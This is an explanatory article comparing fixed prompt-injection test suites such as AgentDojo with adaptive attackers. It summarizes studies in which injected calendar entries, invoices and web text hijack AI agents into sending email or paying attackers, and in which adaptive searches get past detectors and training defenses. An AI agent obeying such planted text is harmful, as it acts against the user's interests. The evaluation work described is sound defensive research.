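# Adaptive attackers and fixed attack suites in testing AI agents against prompt injection

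## Prompt injection and the two ways of testing for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text into the model's input, and the model follows it as though the user or the developer had written it. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a user's task by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system. An agent that follows injected text may send the user's files to a stranger, which is more harmful than a bad answer from a chatbot.

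People test agents against prompt injection in two ways. One is to run a fixed attack suite, a set of injections written in advance and used unchanged against every system. The other is to use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that designs injections for a particular agent and revises them based on the agent's responses or known design. The two methods often give very different results for the same agent.

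### How planted text becomes an instruction

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its input and writes a tool call, then ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Suppose a user asks her agent how many appointments she has on 15 May and what they are about. The model's input holds the developer's instructions, a list of tools and her question. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, which returns the day's entries with their descriptions. One entry began as a meeting invitation from an outsider, and its description includes a request to email the organizer and confirm the room. The model writes its next step from everything in its input, which now includes that request. It may summarize the appointments and mention the odd request. It may also write a call to the email tool, in which case the software uses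 her account to send an email she never requested.

Prompt injection doesn't require breaking into a system. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly say in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (first published in January 2025) that the problem arises because current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside material into one input. Developers can label the outside material and train the model to give it less authority, but the model only learns a tendency to do so, and an attacker can look for wordings that it still obeys.

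The calendar entry is an indirect prompt injection, a term that Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Not what you've signed up for*. "Indirect" means that the attacker never talks to the model. They described how an attacker can leave text on a public web page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or hide it in an image. They also found that text on a web page could steer the model in the Bing chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, even when the user could not see the text.

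A jailbreak is a different attack from a prompt injection, though people often mix up the names, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Testing differs too, because a jailbreaker reads every reply and can respond to it, while someone who hides instructions in a calendar entry may learn only whether an email arrived. A jailbreak test also has to judge how harmful a piece of writing is, whereas an injection test can often just check whether the agent sent the email.

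### A fixed suite: AgentDojo

The most common test environment in this literature is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces with dummy data and working tools. For each workplace, the researchers wrote user tasks, such as the appointment question above, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

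| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car rental) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each security case is a scenario that pairs one user task with one attacker goal and a place to plant the injection. That place is a placeholder in the dummy data, such as the body of an email or a line in a file. Every user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it, so the tester can put the injection somewhere the agent will look.

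After each run, a small program written for that task compares the environment before and after to check, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

The test produces three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. No single measure is enough, since an agent that refuses to do anything has a perfect ASR of zero. A low ASR can also result from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because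 weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection.

Success rates also varied widely around the average. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel task never succeeded. That task required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two.

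The main attack that ships with AgentDojo is a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message the agent must deal with before the user's request. The tester fills in a different goal for each case. The template also addresses the model and the user by name, and AgentDojo reports results for several variations of those names against GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neutral wording ("the model", "the user") and in 47.7% with both names correct. The rate fell to 23.2% when the user's name was wrong and to 23.7% when the model was called Claude. One wrong name therefore halved the measured success rate, although the agent was no safer. Anyone who replays old injections against a new system also risks underestimating its vulnerability because of such mismatches, which may be harder to notice than a wrong name.

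The AgentDojo paper says the benchmark was not meant to be static, because existing injections were generic and it is very easy to build a defense that stops any one specific attack. In AgentDojo's code, an attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each placeholder. A researcher can implement that function with a search procedure as easily as with a template. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoDojo*, an adaptive extension of the benchmark, that most papers on defenses still report a single ASR against the attack strings supplied with AgentDojo.

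"Tested on AgentDojo" can thus refer to either method, and to different sets of cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations, compared with 629 in the original. CAISI fixed bugs in the default scenarios and added attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address. A reader comparing two AgentDojo scores needs to know which version and which attack produced each.

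### Adaptive attackers, and two ways to count success

An adaptive attacker starts with a guess and improves it. In the calendar example, the first entry might simply tell the agent to send an email, and the agent might ignore it. The attacker then rewrites the entry so that the email looks like a step the agent must complete before it can summarize the day, runs the agent again, keeps whichever version did better and continues from there. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle of proposing, scoring and revising as the structure behind most adaptive attacks, and reports using it to get past twelve published defenses. A person, a second language model or a mathematical optimizer can do the revising. Testers separately choose how much of the target the attacker may see, which greatly affects the result.

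When an attacker can try repeatedly, "attack success rate" (ASR) can mean two things. Per-attempt ASR is the share of single injection attempts that succeed. Per-scenario ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated budget.

If an agent faces 10 scenarios with 20 attempts at each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, the per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. The per-scenario ASR is 100% if each scenario had one success, but 10% if all ten successes were in the same scenario. A reported ASR of 5% could therefore describe either an agent that a patient attacker beats in every scenario or an agent that is vulnerable in only one.

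The two rates differ even when the attacker revises nothing, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. CAISI tried each attack 25 times across five attacker goals, and the average success rate rose from 57% for single attempts to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of succeeding on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%. The lower figure suggests that some attacks kept failing however often CAISI repeated them, which an estimate based only on the average single-attempt rate would not have shown.

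AgentDojo can also report a per-scenario figure, and it sometimes counts a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. When it took the best of four phrasings for each case, attack success rose 10% over the strongest single phrasing. Even four tries made a difference, and extra attempts can distort a comparison of the two testing methods. A fixed suite usually gets one attempt per scenario and an adaptive attacker may get hundreds, so some of the gap between their scores comes from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the revisions. A fair comparison would give the fixed suite as many attempts as the attacker had.

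### What the attacker is up against

Defenses against injection fall into five rough families.

- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input, for instance by putting delimiters around tool results or by repeating the user's request after them.
- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of injections so that it learns to carry on with the user's task.
- Detectors are separate classifiers that read the incoming text (or the agent's output) and block whatever looks like an attack.
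- Secret-based checks rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know; one of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection.
- Out-of-model defenses leave the model as it is and restrict the agent's actions by rules enforced in ordinary software, so that an agent asked to summarize a calendar has no way to send email at all.

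Papers classify defenses differently, so it is safer to look at what a defense does than at what its authors call it. Nasr and colleagues use the first four families to sort the defenses they attacked. Ma and colleagues use three categories (prompt-level, filter-based and system-level) and place defenses that rely on training in two of them.

### An old lesson from cryptography and image recognition

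The case for adaptive testing is much older than language models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Someone testing an agent should likewise assume that the attacker has read about the defense. The defense can depend on a secret, but the secret should be something small that the operator can replace after a leak, like a key, rather than the design.

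Machine learning researchers relearned the rule on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers find these changes by following the gradient, a calculation of which small pixel adjustments would push the classifier furthest toward error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference whose developers claimed they would hold against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. Some did this by passing the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient, which blocked the standard attacks.

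The harmful images still existed, but the attack could no longer find them. In one method, Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier as normal but calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This approximation was accurate enough to guide the attack. With this and related methods, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defenses, gives the general rule that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient", since every existing attack was tuned on earlier defenses and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to security.

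Researchers took the advice to test adaptively, but this was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of defenses tested adaptively by their developers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and got past every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault was that defenders had reused an adaptive attack designed for another defense without working out how to break their own, so the attack was in effect a fixed test.

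## What happened when published defenses were attacked adaptively

Nasr and colleagues, a team of fourteen from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organizations, attacked twelve defenses for language models. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates (ASR) near zero, but the team got past all twelve, and its ASR was above 90% for most of them. The team released its results in October 2025 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Two of its members, Tramèr and Carlini, had helped break thirteen image-classifier defenses in a similar exercise in 2020.

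The study used models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its percentages don't describe current agents. It is still useful because the team ran both a fixed attack and an adaptive one against the same agents.

### Twelve defenses and up to 800 tries

Only ten of the study's twelve defenses provide evidence about prompt injection, because the other two are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO does this by adding optimized text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers does it by retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues tested both with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and reached an attack success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

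StruQ and Data Sentinel do defend against injection, but the team attacked them in tests where the model had no tools. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase and succeeded in every case. To beat Data Sentinel, the hidden-key check described earlier, the attacker had to pass the check and switch the model from one text-classification task to another, for example from judging the mood of a text to spotting spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

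The other eight protected agents in AgentDojo.

- Spotlighting adds delimiters so that the model can tell the user's request from tool results, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the tool results.
- MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor look for injections in the text.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

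The team ran these tests on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace environments, leaving out Banking because it considered that environment less realistic for today's agents. The fixed attack used AgentDojo's "important message" template once per scenario. The adaptive attack was an automated search in which a language model wrote new injections based on the results of earlier ones. It could use up to 800 queries per scenario, each a run of the agent with one candidate injection. The search succeeded on a scenario as soon as any candidate made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

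The table shows selected results. The utility figures are for runs without an attack and cover the whole benchmark rather than the 80 scenarios.

| Model | Added defense | Static ASR (one try) | Search ASR (up to 800 tries) | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
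| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, whereas the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested a new defense on that model by replaying the template would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have wrongly credited the defense.

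On other models, the template was enough to expose a weak defense. It succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios without a defense and in 28% with Spotlighting. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in 35% with or without PromptGuard. The template's results were most misleading where a defense had been trained to recognize or ignore that kind of text. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the template reached only 5% in the new test, compared with 35% on the ordinary Llama model, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The training raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 14 to 37, but anyone who can test on a copy of the agent can easily run that many.

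Nasr and colleagues calculated that median only from the scenarios where the search succeeded. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search failed in 53% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios would be more than 800 queries, not 73.5.

An ASR above 90% was also less common across individual agents than the headline result implies. With seven added defenses and four models, the search reached 90% or more in 14 of the 28 pairs. Ten of the other 14 involved GPT-5 Mini or PIGuard, and the lowest ASR was the 47% mentioned above. The team expected that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this. A longer search would probably have added little, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

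PIGuard resisted the attacks best overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that removes a lot of ordinary text is bound to remove some attacks too. Nasr and colleagues thought it unclear whether the detectors would still resist any attacks if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

The successful injections were fairly ordinary. A common approach was to present the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to finish before it could answer the user. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which does little against this approach because the injected step looks like part of that request. The attacker defeated StruQ by imitating messages from the system's developer. Many of the injections that got past the detectors read like routine office notes, so a detector could hardly block them without also blocking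 harmless notes. The team noticed no strategy in the search results that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

### Would more tries have been enough?

The table's static ASR column gives the per-attempt rate for one template, while the search column gives the per-scenario rate for the best of up to 800 tries.

This difference in the number of tries could matter a great deal. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of obeying the template on each try, independently and in every scenario, a tester who ran each of the 80 scenarios once would see no successes about two times in three. An attacker who repeated the same text 800 times in each scenario would succeed in about 98% of them. A static result of 0% is therefore compatible, in theory, with a very high per-scenario ASR from repetition alone. Nasr and colleagues do not report giving the template 800 tries.

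Repetition is unlikely to explain everything, though. Real attempts are not independent, as CAISI's repeated attacks suggested, and some defenses respond to the same text in the same way every time. PIGuard is a classifier, so if it blocks an injection once, it will block the identical injection on the next 799 tries. PIGuard reduced the template's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0%, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios, which required different wording.

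Varied wording doesn't require adaptation, since someone could write 800 different injections in advance and replay them. Nasr and colleagues did not compare such a fixed list with an adaptive attack either, but their attack on Data Sentinel suggests that feedback mattered. They trained the attacking model by rewarding successful injections, and its early attempts all failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked, quickly refined them and arrived at a text that exploited details of the defense. A fixed list would have needed a similar text from the start.

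For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to succeed, as a real attacker would. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defense can fail, but a poor way to rank defenses. They warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable from one defense to another. For instance, the 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from tests of harmful writing, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign comes from tests of tool calls.

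Comparisons within the AgentDojo results are fairer, because the team used the same search and the same scenarios throughout. But the team ran only one search per scenario and reports that results varied a lot between runs. Spotlighting appears to help GPT-5 Mini, where it lowered the search ASR from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, and it seems to conflict with the team's conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. However, Spotlighting changed the search ASR by at most three percentage points on the other three models. Only repeated searches could show whether the effect on GPT-5 Mini was real.

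The twelve defenses are also not a random sample of all defenses. The team left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside content, because the team's attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are strong evidence about defenses that rely on a model to recognize or resist malicious text, but they provide no evidence about the omitted designs.

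### Trying new attacks on new tasks

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had already avoided the problem of unequal tries in a test of an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The upgraded model resisted known injections much better than the previous version and was among the most resistant models of its day on AgentDojo.

CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack.

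The attackers could make unlimited attempts while writing an attack, but only the finished attack was scored, on new tasks and without further revision. The rise of 70 percentage points therefore can't come from picking one lucky attempt among hundreds in each scenario. By comparison, 25 repeats added 23 points in CAISI's separate experiment, which used a different set of attacker goals.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although the team had written them for Workspace. This makes it less likely that the attacks exploited quirks of Workspace's email and calendar tasks. An attacker may therefore not need detailed knowledge of the agent's environment.

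Both percentages are for the best of several attacks, so some selection bias remains. If the team tried many more new attacks than old ones, the new ones had a better chance of producing a high score. CAISI does not give the number of attacks or the hours that went into them, so its result can't show how much effort a similar rise would take against another model. The result also covers only one model, now two years old. The method is still worth copying, because a tester who develops injections on some user tasks and scores them on others gets a figure that is much easier to compare with a fixed suite's result.

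### The same kind of optimizer, with and without the defense in view

Another way to isolate the effect of adaptation is to compare two attackers that both optimize their injections, only one of which takes the defense into account. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, as part of a broader test of eight defenses.

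One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and another on Llama 3 8B, both small open models. The Vicuna agent used all eight defenses, and the Llama agent used six because its fixed conversation format left no room for the other two. The attacker had the weights of the agent and any detector, and used their gradients to find a string of characters to place next to the malicious instruction so that the agent was more likely to obey it.

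Zhan and colleagues drew their 100 test cases at random from the 1,054 in the InjecAgent benchmark. Half of the sample involved direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half involved stealing data. InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo because it assumes that the agent has already fetched the poisoned content and checks only the agent's next one or two outputs.

Without any defense, the original injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. After the attacker adapted to each defense, the injections succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defense on both agents. One defense, the Protect AI detector that Nasr and colleagues later attacked, flagged 61% of the original injections on the Vicuna agent and 1% of the adapted ones.

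The direct comparison covers two defenses designed to stop optimized strings, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, because optimized strings often look like gibberish. Paraphrasing rewrites the incoming text to try to destroy the exact characters that the attack relies on. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense against strings optimized for an undefended agent and strings optimized to account for the defense. In the four combinations of defense and agent, adapting to the defense raised the ASR from 24% to 76%, from 22% to 61%, from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%.

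The attacker who allowed for the defense did much better. The reason can't simply be that this attacker searched for better text while the other used a handwritten one, because an optimizer produced both sets of strings. In most cases, strings made for a given defense worked better against it than strings made for any other. Image researchers had been misled in the same way when they reused adaptive attacks made for other defenses.

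The absolute numbers from Zhan and colleagues are weaker evidence about commercial agents, whose weights outsiders rarely have. The study also optimized its attack strings only for the agent's first step after reading the poisoned content. The strings hardly raised the success rate of the second step of data theft, in which the agent sends the stolen information to the attacker. The study did not measure utility, so it can't show whether any of the defenses was worth having.

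The CAISI result and this comparison suggest that extra tries do not explain the whole gap in Nasr and colleagues' table. An agent can score near zero against known injections and still follow one designed specifically for that agent. How much of the gap comes from adaptation is unknown, and it cannot be calculated by subtracting the static ASR from the search ASR.

### AutoDojo: a cheaper attacker and newer models

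In 2026, Ma and colleagues introduced AutoDojo, an adaptive extension of AgentDojo, and tested ten defenses on five models, most of them small and cheap to run. Six of the defenses work by prompting or by filtering what the agent reads. The other four restrict the agent's actions from outside the model, and most of these resisted the attacks better than the first six.

AutoDojo's attacker chooses a goal and a place to plant text, such as a bill that the user may ask the agent to pay. A language model receives a list of earlier injections and the number of user tasks on which each succeeded. It reasons about why some did better, then writes one new injection. AutoDojo tries the new injection on the user tasks that lead the agent to that place and adds the result to the list. After six rounds, the attacker submits the best new injection. The attacker never sees the agent's replies and isn't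 told which defense is running.

In AutoDojo, one text has to work for many different requests, and the paper reports the share of cases in which it succeeds. The search by Nasr and colleagues could use a different injection for each scenario and needed only one success. AutoDojo's comparison with the static template is therefore much fairer. It still favors the adaptive attacker somewhat, because six rounds can involve more than a hundred runs of the agent and Ma and colleagues describe no separate set of user tasks for the final score.

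They used 389 cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments. They dropped Workspace because in about half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Each cell in the table gives the ASR of AgentDojo's template first and AutoDojo's second. Protect AI and PIGuard are the same detectors as before. DataFilter is a language model that reads each tool result and deletes any instructions it judges to be injected.

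| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Protect AI | DataFilter | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 52.4% | 51.7% → 46.8% | 7.2% → 15.4% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 0.0% → 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 8.7% | 3.1% → 5.4% | 3.1% → 2.8% | 0.8% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 34.7% | 54.5% → 36.2% | 4.6% → 6.4% | 14.4% → 26.5% | 0.0% → 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% → 16.5% | 13.9% → 13.4% | 4.6% → 7.2% | 2.3% → 14.7% | 0.0% → 10.5% |
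| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 2.8% → 1.3% | 0.0% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.8% |

The template had no successes against PIGuard in 389 cases on any of the five models. AutoDojo succeeded on all five, though in only 0.8% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues also varied the number of rounds on GPT-4o-mini, where the attacker's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain over the template came from the first rewrites, so persistence alone can't explain it.

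In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file that the attacker has edited. In the static version, the bill contains a block of text telling the agent to send money to the attacker. PIGuard deletes nearly all of this text and leaves a harmless fragment. AutoDojo rewrites the attack as an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard finds no sentence that looks like a command and lets the file through, so the agent pays the invoice as the user asked.

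PIGuard still gave some protection against AutoDojo, whose ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 28.0% with it and 52.4% without it. But PIGuard also lowered the five agents' completion rates on user tasks by 23 to 44 percentage points. DataFilter lowered them by at most about five points, but AutoDojo raised the ASR against DataFilter on every model. A fixed suite would have made both defenses look considerably safer than they were, at least on the more vulnerable models.

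Spotlighting and PromptGuard gave little protection even against the template. With either defense, the template succeeded in more than 40% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and AutoDojo succeeded less often. AutoDojo did worse because it must submit a newly written injection, even if one of the existing texts it started from works better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to measure what new writing adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so a tester should take the higher of the template's and AutoDojo's results for each combination of attacker goal and injection location.

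The results also depend on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A request to change an address to one given in the prompt leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the agent's actions to whoever wrote the list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything and 54.2% where the user left the action open. With Protect AI, the rates were 3.9% and 45.8%. The open-ended group had only 24 cases, from four user tasks. Two of the three environments in AgentDyn, a second benchmark, showed a similar pattern. A test built mostly from precise requests may still overstate how well an agent resists injection when people give it open-ended tasks.

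The main result for the detectors also held on AgentDyn. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ASR was 14.8% against PIGuard (6.6% for the template) and 19.1% against Protect AI (8.2% for the template). The detectors also reduced utility more than they had on AgentDojo. With Protect AI in place, the agent completed one of the 60 user tasks.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to expose a defense's weaknesses. Ma and colleagues gave four other published attack methods the same number of agent runs as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four had a 5.7% success rate, while AutoDojo had 33.4%. Someone who tested only those four methods on that budget could have accurately reported that DataFilter kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 6%. The budget put methods that normally need more runs at a disadvantage, and two of them improved with the longer training that their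 developers recommend. AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight of the ten defenses.

AutoDojo's attack success rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but this doesn't show that agents became safer between the two studies, because the attackers and models differ. AutoDojo's attacker has fewer rounds and less feedback, and it must use the same text for many requests. Nasr and colleagues' search also received the detectors' confidence scores. Some newer models do seem to resist the standard template on their own. With no defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in 0.3% of cases.

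Ma and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a larger model. The template succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without a defense and in none with PIGuard, while AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% with PIGuard. Differences of a few percentage points are uncertain because the study reports single runs without error ranges, and the researchers base their findings on the large gaps. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the rise from 0.0% to 0.8% with PIGuard is three cases out of 389.

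## When a fixed attack suite is the right test

Fixed suites are useful even though they miss attacks designed for a particular agent. Because the attacks stay the same, a tester can rerun them after every change to the agent and attribute any difference in results beyond chance to that change.

### Comparing versions and catching regressions

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) used fixed suites this way in *RAISED*, which introduces a method of training models to ignore injections. They compared it with SecAlign++, the training recipe behind MetaSecAlign. When they trained the open model Nemotron with SecAlign++ for 625 steps instead of 313, its attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Both versions faced the same attacks, so the researchers could weigh the extra security against the lost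 ability. They used the shorter training in their main comparison.

An adaptive attacker makes such comparisons harder, because the score also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested an attacker that was allowed 150 queries per scenario. It succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 27% of scenarios when it ran on that same model and in 66% when it ran on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who upgrades the attacker between releases could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for a decline in the agent's safety.

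Outsiders often can't rerun an adaptive attack because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. A fixed suite is easier to share and apply uniformly. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four environments under the same scoring rules.

Fixed suites also need far fewer runs. One attempt at each of AgentDojo's original 629 cases takes 629 runs, whereas Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 queries on each of 100 scenarios, or up to 32,000 in total. A developer can therefore run a fixed suite after every change to the agent's prompt or tools. An email assistant that starts to obey an injection it ignored last month has regressed, however old the injection is, so a suite remains useful even after every attack in it has failed for a year.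 The tester should compare results case by case, because ten new failures and ten new successes would leave the total unchanged.

A fixed suite can also show whether an agent falls for crude attacks, which exist on the public web. Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known injections. They mostly found experiments and pranks that did not use the advanced strategies in recent research, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

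Google's scan is weak evidence that skilled attackers are rare. SecurityWeek describes it as a search for known patterns, and such a search is likely to miss new ones. The scan also excluded social media, which Google left for a later study.

### The case for a static threat model

Dhouib and colleagues defend testing only against static attacks. In their threat model, the attacker controls the output of one or more tools and inserts text chosen independently of the defended model. They argue that an attacker who can query that model repeatedly and tailor the text to it has an additional capability, so whether a defense survives such an attacker is a "distinct question". They limit their claims to static attacks and call adaptive robustness an open question, after their attempt at adaptive testing gave no usable result.

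A fixed attack suite is a reasonable test of defenses against attackers who reuse old text. Someone who posts the same injection on a thousand web pages, for example, may never learn which agents read it. RAISED is a valuable improvement against such attackers. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of user tasks completed when not under attack fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. The training injections came from the model itself rather than from AgentDojo, so memorization of AgentDojo's template is unlikely to explain the lower attack success rate.

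Attackers have no reason to satisfy the independence assumption. Gavish (2026), of Google's GenAI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The static threat model leaves out attackers who can practice on a copy of the agent. Such an attacker can open an account with the same product, refine an injection there without any feedback from the victim, and then plant the finished version for other users. CAISI's test on new user tasks showed that an attack finished in advance can still work.

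A fixed suite doesn't cover all static attacks either. An injection that someone writes next year for no particular agent is also static, but it isn't in today's suite. Results also vary widely between existing suites. With no defense, Gemma followed the injections in 1.0% of InjecAgent's basic cases, 39.5% of AgentDojo's and 53.4% of AgentDyn's. Someone who had run only InjecAgent would have thought the model hardly needed a defense. *RAISED* is more convincing because it reports results on all three suites.

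### How a suite loses its value

Developers learn from the attacks that testers use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose injections are used to train OpenAI's models. Successive versions of it have been used in training every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may really have become safer, but a suite made from those attacks would now mainly test whether the training worked.

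A defense may also learn what the attacks look like instead of what makes them harmful. Ma and colleagues cite *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) as evidence that this happens. Such learning would explain why MetaSecAlign did well against AgentDojo's template but failed against rewritten injections.

Attacks also become less effective as models change. InjecAgent includes "enhanced" injections that were supposed to be stronger than its basic ones. But Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that on GPT-4o, the basic injections succeeded in 8.3% of cases and the enhanced ones in 3.8%. They suspect that the enhanced text looks too obviously malicious.

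Eventually a suite becomes saturated, meaning that nearly all agents score close to the best possible result and the suite no longer separates them. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, where the usual attacker goals didn't reveal a considerable difference between two models. With fixed attacker goals and one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% on Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task, the rates were 13.7% and 3.4%.

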